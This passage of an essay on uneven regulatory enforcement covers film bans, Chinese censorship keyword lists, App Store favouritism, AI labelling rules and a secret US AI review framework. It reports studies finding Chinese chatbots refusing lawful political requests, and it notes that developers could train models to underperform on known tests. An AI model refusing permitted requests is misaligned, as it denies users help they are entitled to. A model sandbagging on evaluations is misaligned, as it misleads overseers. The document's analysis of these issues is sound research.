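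The councils' procedures differed as much as their decisions. The BBFC's own account, *Monty Python's Life Of Brian*, states that all 101 councils viewed the film, but Egan found that Harrogate and Thanet banned it without seeing it. Thanet reversed its ban two months later. East Hampshire received more than 40 letters and left the decision to five councillors, who met in private. According to Liphook Herald's *To aptly paraphrase the great John Cleese*, three voted for an X and two for a ban, so none supported the national certificate. The public argument was mostly about blasphemy, but the BBFC found that most councils worried more about swearing and nudity.

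The local bans were partly ineffective, because coachloads of people from Plymouth and East Devon went to see the film in Exeter, where one cinema was full every night. In Bournemouth, an X certificate kept the film out of cinemas for about 35 years, until a train driver asked the council to change it, according to the BBC's *Monty Python's Life of Brian goes public in Bournemouth after 35 years*. By then the BBFC had long since passed the film on video for anyone aged 15 or over, but the council had apparently never reviewed its own decision.

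### Different lists under the same law

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, but it describes forbidden content in vague terms such as "disrupting social order", so each company has to work out which words to block. Some apps used to store their lists of blocked words on the user's device, which let researchers extract the complete lists.

Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, extracted 17,547 keywords from four video platforms and found little overlap between companies. An earlier comparison of two chat programs had found only 3% overlap. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, followed three of the platforms for a year in *Harmonized Histories?* (2016). The companies often added words in response to news events. They also blocked the names of their competitors, probably for commercial reasons.

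Mobile games allowed a better test of who decides what to block, because there are so many of them. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, found 132 keyword lists in a sample of 836 games and measured how similar each pair of lists was. Games from the same city did not have similar lists (the correlation was −0.01), as would be expected if city or provincial officials had dictated the words. Nor did games of the same genre. Lists were more alike when games shared a publisher (0.15) or a developer (0.17), or when regulators had approved them at around the same time (0.16). In a second sample of 167 lists, the correlation with approval date disappeared, while those with publisher and developer rose to 0.21 and 0.23.

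These correlations are low, so most of the variation is unexplained, and some developers may have copied a list from one game to the next. But games companies had to submit their lists to regulators, so officials received very different lists under the same rules and apparently accepted them.

The number of rules also doesn't reliably show how strict a company is. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight platforms that people in China can use to search. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had more rules than Microsoft's Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Foreign companies may be more cautious because they have less influence with officials, though one company isn't enough to establish that.

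### Orders that Weibo ignored

Companies sometimes disobey direct government orders. In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) analysed leaked documents from Sina Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and found that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. Miller attributes this mainly to competition with Tencent, because Sina worried about censoring more strictly than its rival.

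The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016) describes Weibo censorship logs from 2011 to 2014 that a former employee leaked. In January 2013, during a protest over the rewriting of a newspaper editorial, managers told their censors not to be stricter than Tencent. Some government orders named particular posts or accounts, while others only passed on the "spirit" of a government meeting. The orders came from many government bodies, and the former employee said that even the agriculture ministry could have posts removed. Miller found that this fragmentation weakened the government's control over the company.

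Weibo also had too few people to apply every rule to every post. It had about 150 censors, and former staff told Reuters in 2013 that the company processed about three million posts a day. That is about 20,000 per censor if all of them worked every day. Software selected posts for review, and managers decided each day what mattered most.

Large platform companies such as Tencent and Sina can resist some pressure because the state needs their technical expertise and their users, according to Sinica Podcast's *Governing Digital China*. But the state can still punish them. In 2014 the authorities fined Sina 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences. Fanfou, China's first microblogging service, was offline for 16 months from 2009 after its users posted about riots in the city of Urumqi.

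### Large and small developers in the App Store

Bargaining power also matters when the reviewer is a private company. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber's iPhone app had secretly identified phones even after their owners deleted it, which broke Apple's privacy rules. Uber had hidden this from Apple by making the app behave differently for anyone at Apple's headquarters. After Apple found out, its chief executive, Tim Cook, met Uber's chief executive in early 2015 and told him that Apple would remove the app from its store unless Uber stopped. Uber complied, and Apple kept the app in the store.

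Uber had deliberately made its app behave differently for Apple's reviewers than for users. Apple would probably have removed an unknown developer's app for the same thing without granting a meeting. Large developers can also negotiate lower commissions. Emails published by a congressional committee in 2020 showed that Apple had offered Amazon a 15% commission on new video subscriptions, half its usual rate.

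But Apple removed Fortnite within hours of Epic's open breach, even though Epic was a large developer. Uber hid its violation and backed down in private, while Epic wanted a public fight, so the companies' conduct may explain the difference in treatment better than their size does. A proper measure of favouritism would compare Apple's decisions on similar violations by large and small developers.

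### What officials actually pursue

Chinese content law covers far more than officials try to remove. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that harsh criticism of the government often stayed online, while censors were much more likely to remove posts that could help people organise. Criticism can show leaders where local officials are failing, but organised crowds threaten the leaders themselves.

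The Weibo logs fit this account. During the 2013 newspaper protest, managers told censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief and calls for him to resign, but added that "ordinary negative posts do not need to be censored".

Knockel and his co-authors dispute the theory, because the keyword lists they extracted covered criticism of the government as well as collective action. Both findings could be right. A keyword filter blocks every message containing a listed word, but a person reading a post can let mild criticism through.

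Officials' priorities also change over time. Chinese authorities have run yearly campaigns to clean up the internet since 2013. According to Citizen Lab, these focused on pornography at first, but included "historical nihilism" (accounts of the past that the Communist Party rejects) by 2021 and fortune-telling in 2022. A website can therefore publish the same material for years before it suddenly gets into trouble. Complaints can also cause sudden trouble, as they did for the comedians Li Haoshi and Guo Degang.

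A campaign can even widen the gap between submitted and deployed behaviour. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic content. The CAC had pushed these companies to change their services from earlier versions, including any it had already approved.

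### The same questions to different Chinese chatbots

Chinese chatbots refuse political questions at very different rates, which suggests that companies don't all apply China's rules in the same way. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

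ChatGLM's low rate isn't good evidence of lenient enforcement, because the version tested came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. The other three models' rates still differed by almost a factor of two, but those models date from different years, so some of the variation may reflect changes over time rather than differences between companies.

The ranking also depends on what the researchers count. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, a rate similar to that of the American models and lower than DeepSeek's 22%. Some of these errors hide information as effectively as a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017, as a Japanese scientist.

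Other tests have found even larger differences. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, gave the same 10,030 sensitive prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no clear pattern. The models may have refused some of those questions only because they didn't recognise the name.

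Companies seem to agree on the most sensitive subjects and differ on the rest. Most of QwQ-32B's 13 refusals concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three leading Chinese chatbots, and none gave any information about Liu Xiaobo. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions.

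### Stricter than the censors

Chinese chatbots may also be stricter than human censors. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 lawful, peaceful political requests, such as help with organising a petition. Versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, the models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% and 0%.

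Requests for help organising people failed more often than requests to express an opinion (60% against 33%). This was true even when the activity supported the government (54% against 24%), as the theory about collective action predicts. But the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government without organising anyone, although Weibo's censors had instructions to leave much of that kind of criticism alone.

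Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have little reason to be as selective as the state. A company risks punishment if its chatbot says too much, but gains nothing from helping officials learn about public complaints. The study can't rule out other causes, such as training data or general safety training. When the researchers asked the models only to classify the requests, Doubao refused 62 of 432 times and the other three never did, so the companies don't all set the same threshold for refusal.

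The filing procedure allows these differences because each company writes its own test questions and the national standard doesn't define a refusal. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but 2% in English. An inspector who counted only outright refusals would therefore underestimate how much a chatbot withholds in Chinese.

### Labels on AI-generated content

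Since September 2025, Chinese AI services have had to use hidden data to mark the files they generate as AI-made, and add a visible label if the content might mislead people. Platforms such as social networks must detect unlabelled AI content and mark it. The rules come with a mandatory technical standard, so they are much more precise than the old lists of forbidden subjects.

Compliance varies even within one company. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) compares three services owned by ByteDance. Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who want video without a visible label. Dreamina labels free users' images but lets paying users have unlabelled ones. Seedance 2.0, which is aimed at foreign customers and doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules, leaves the visible label off by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

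Platforms enforce the rules differently because their business interests differ. The social network Rednote, which depends on contact between real people, dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026. Qian argues that a platform whose income depends on traffic has less reason to remove popular AI videos. Even on Rednote, Qian found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels in early June. A screenshot can remove the hidden data that identifies content as AI-generated, and detection software is unreliable. Commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated pictures but only 55% of real photographs that AI had partly altered.

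The standard specifies what a label must look like but not what share of unlabelled content a platform has to catch. Officials therefore have to decide how much failure to tolerate, and Qian thinks they use periodic campaigns to keep failures within limits. One two-month campaign dealt with 960,000 items, including other kinds of violation, while Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. Nobody has published a compliance rate based on a random sample, so it isn't clear whether labelling is improving.

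### Rules that only some companies have read

In the United States, some companies have more access to the rules than others. The White House previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models only to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

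Critics argue that secrecy helps companies that are already large. A developer that has read the framework can run the relevant tests early, build the right safeguards and plan its launch around the review. A newcomer has to guess, and may spend millions of dollars training a model without knowing whether the government will want to examine it. Investors will probably see that uncertainty as another reason to back an established company.

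Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework. The government hadn't disclosed the framework's terms, its legal basis or which companies were taking part. If one company waits a week for a review and another waits a month, outsiders can't tell whether the second had a more dangerous model or weaker ties to the White House.

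Security is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the framework secret. The framework relies on classified tests of hacking ability, and publishing them could show foreign governments what American testers look for and what they might miss. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the known tests while keeping the ability. The advantage to large companies may be small for now, since few others can build a model that would qualify for review.

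But the arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the tests and thresholds. An attacker would learn very little if officials published the deadlines, the legal basis, the appeal process and the rules for choosing early partners. If the thresholds have to stay secret, officials could still brief any developer close to reaching them, whatever its size.

### Europe's national authorities

The EU's AI Act applies the same rules in 27 countries but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2, 2025. Denmark passed the necessary law in time, but Germany and many other countries missed the deadline. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives the late countries more time.

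Naming an authority is also easier than finding staff who can test an AI system. Because most providers will assess themselves, a recruitment tool sold across Europe could get a thorough official examination in one country and none in another, with the same CE mark in both. Qian reports that the provincial offices that assess AI services in China vary in rigour, so companies there may already face similar differences.

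### What approvals and violation counts mean

When review is uneven, two approvals can look identical but provide very different evidence. One company may have written difficult test questions and faced a demanding provincial office, while another wrote easy questions and faced a lenient one, yet both receive a filing number. A customer can't compare the approvals without knowing what questions each company used, how it judged the answers and what officials checked.

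Violation counts can be just as misleading. If one province finds 30 violations among 1,000 chatbots and another finds 10 among 100, the second has fewer violations but a higher violation rate, 10% compared with 3%. Even the rates aren't comparable if the second province tested only chatbots that had attracted complaints. A regulator that publishes violations should also publish how many systems it checked and how it chose them.

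A sudden rise in recorded violations is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a campaign triples the number of inspections, inspectors will probably find more violations even if companies are behaving better.

### When discretion works better

Some unevenness is deliberate and useful. In the Gujarat trials, targeted inspections appeared to reduce pollution much more than random ones. An AI regulator with a small staff would waste much of its time if it examined a homework helper as closely as a chatbot that gives medical advice.

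Discretion can also make enforcement less harsh. Weibo's managers sometimes stopped users from sharing a post instead of hiding it completely, and 62 of the 101 councils that considered *Life of Brian* left its certificate unchanged. A uniform rule would have prevented 39 local bans, but only because the national board happened to be more liberal than those councils. If the board had banned the film, people could have seen it in a cinema only where a council chose to allow it.

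Inspecting some companies more than others is easiest to defend when officials choose them because of the risk to the public, and much harder when officials go after whoever attracts the most complaints or spare a company because it is powerful. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applies, since a company that gets few inspections may be safe or well connected. If officials wrote down their reason for each inspection beforehand, an auditor could check whether those reasons were based on risk.
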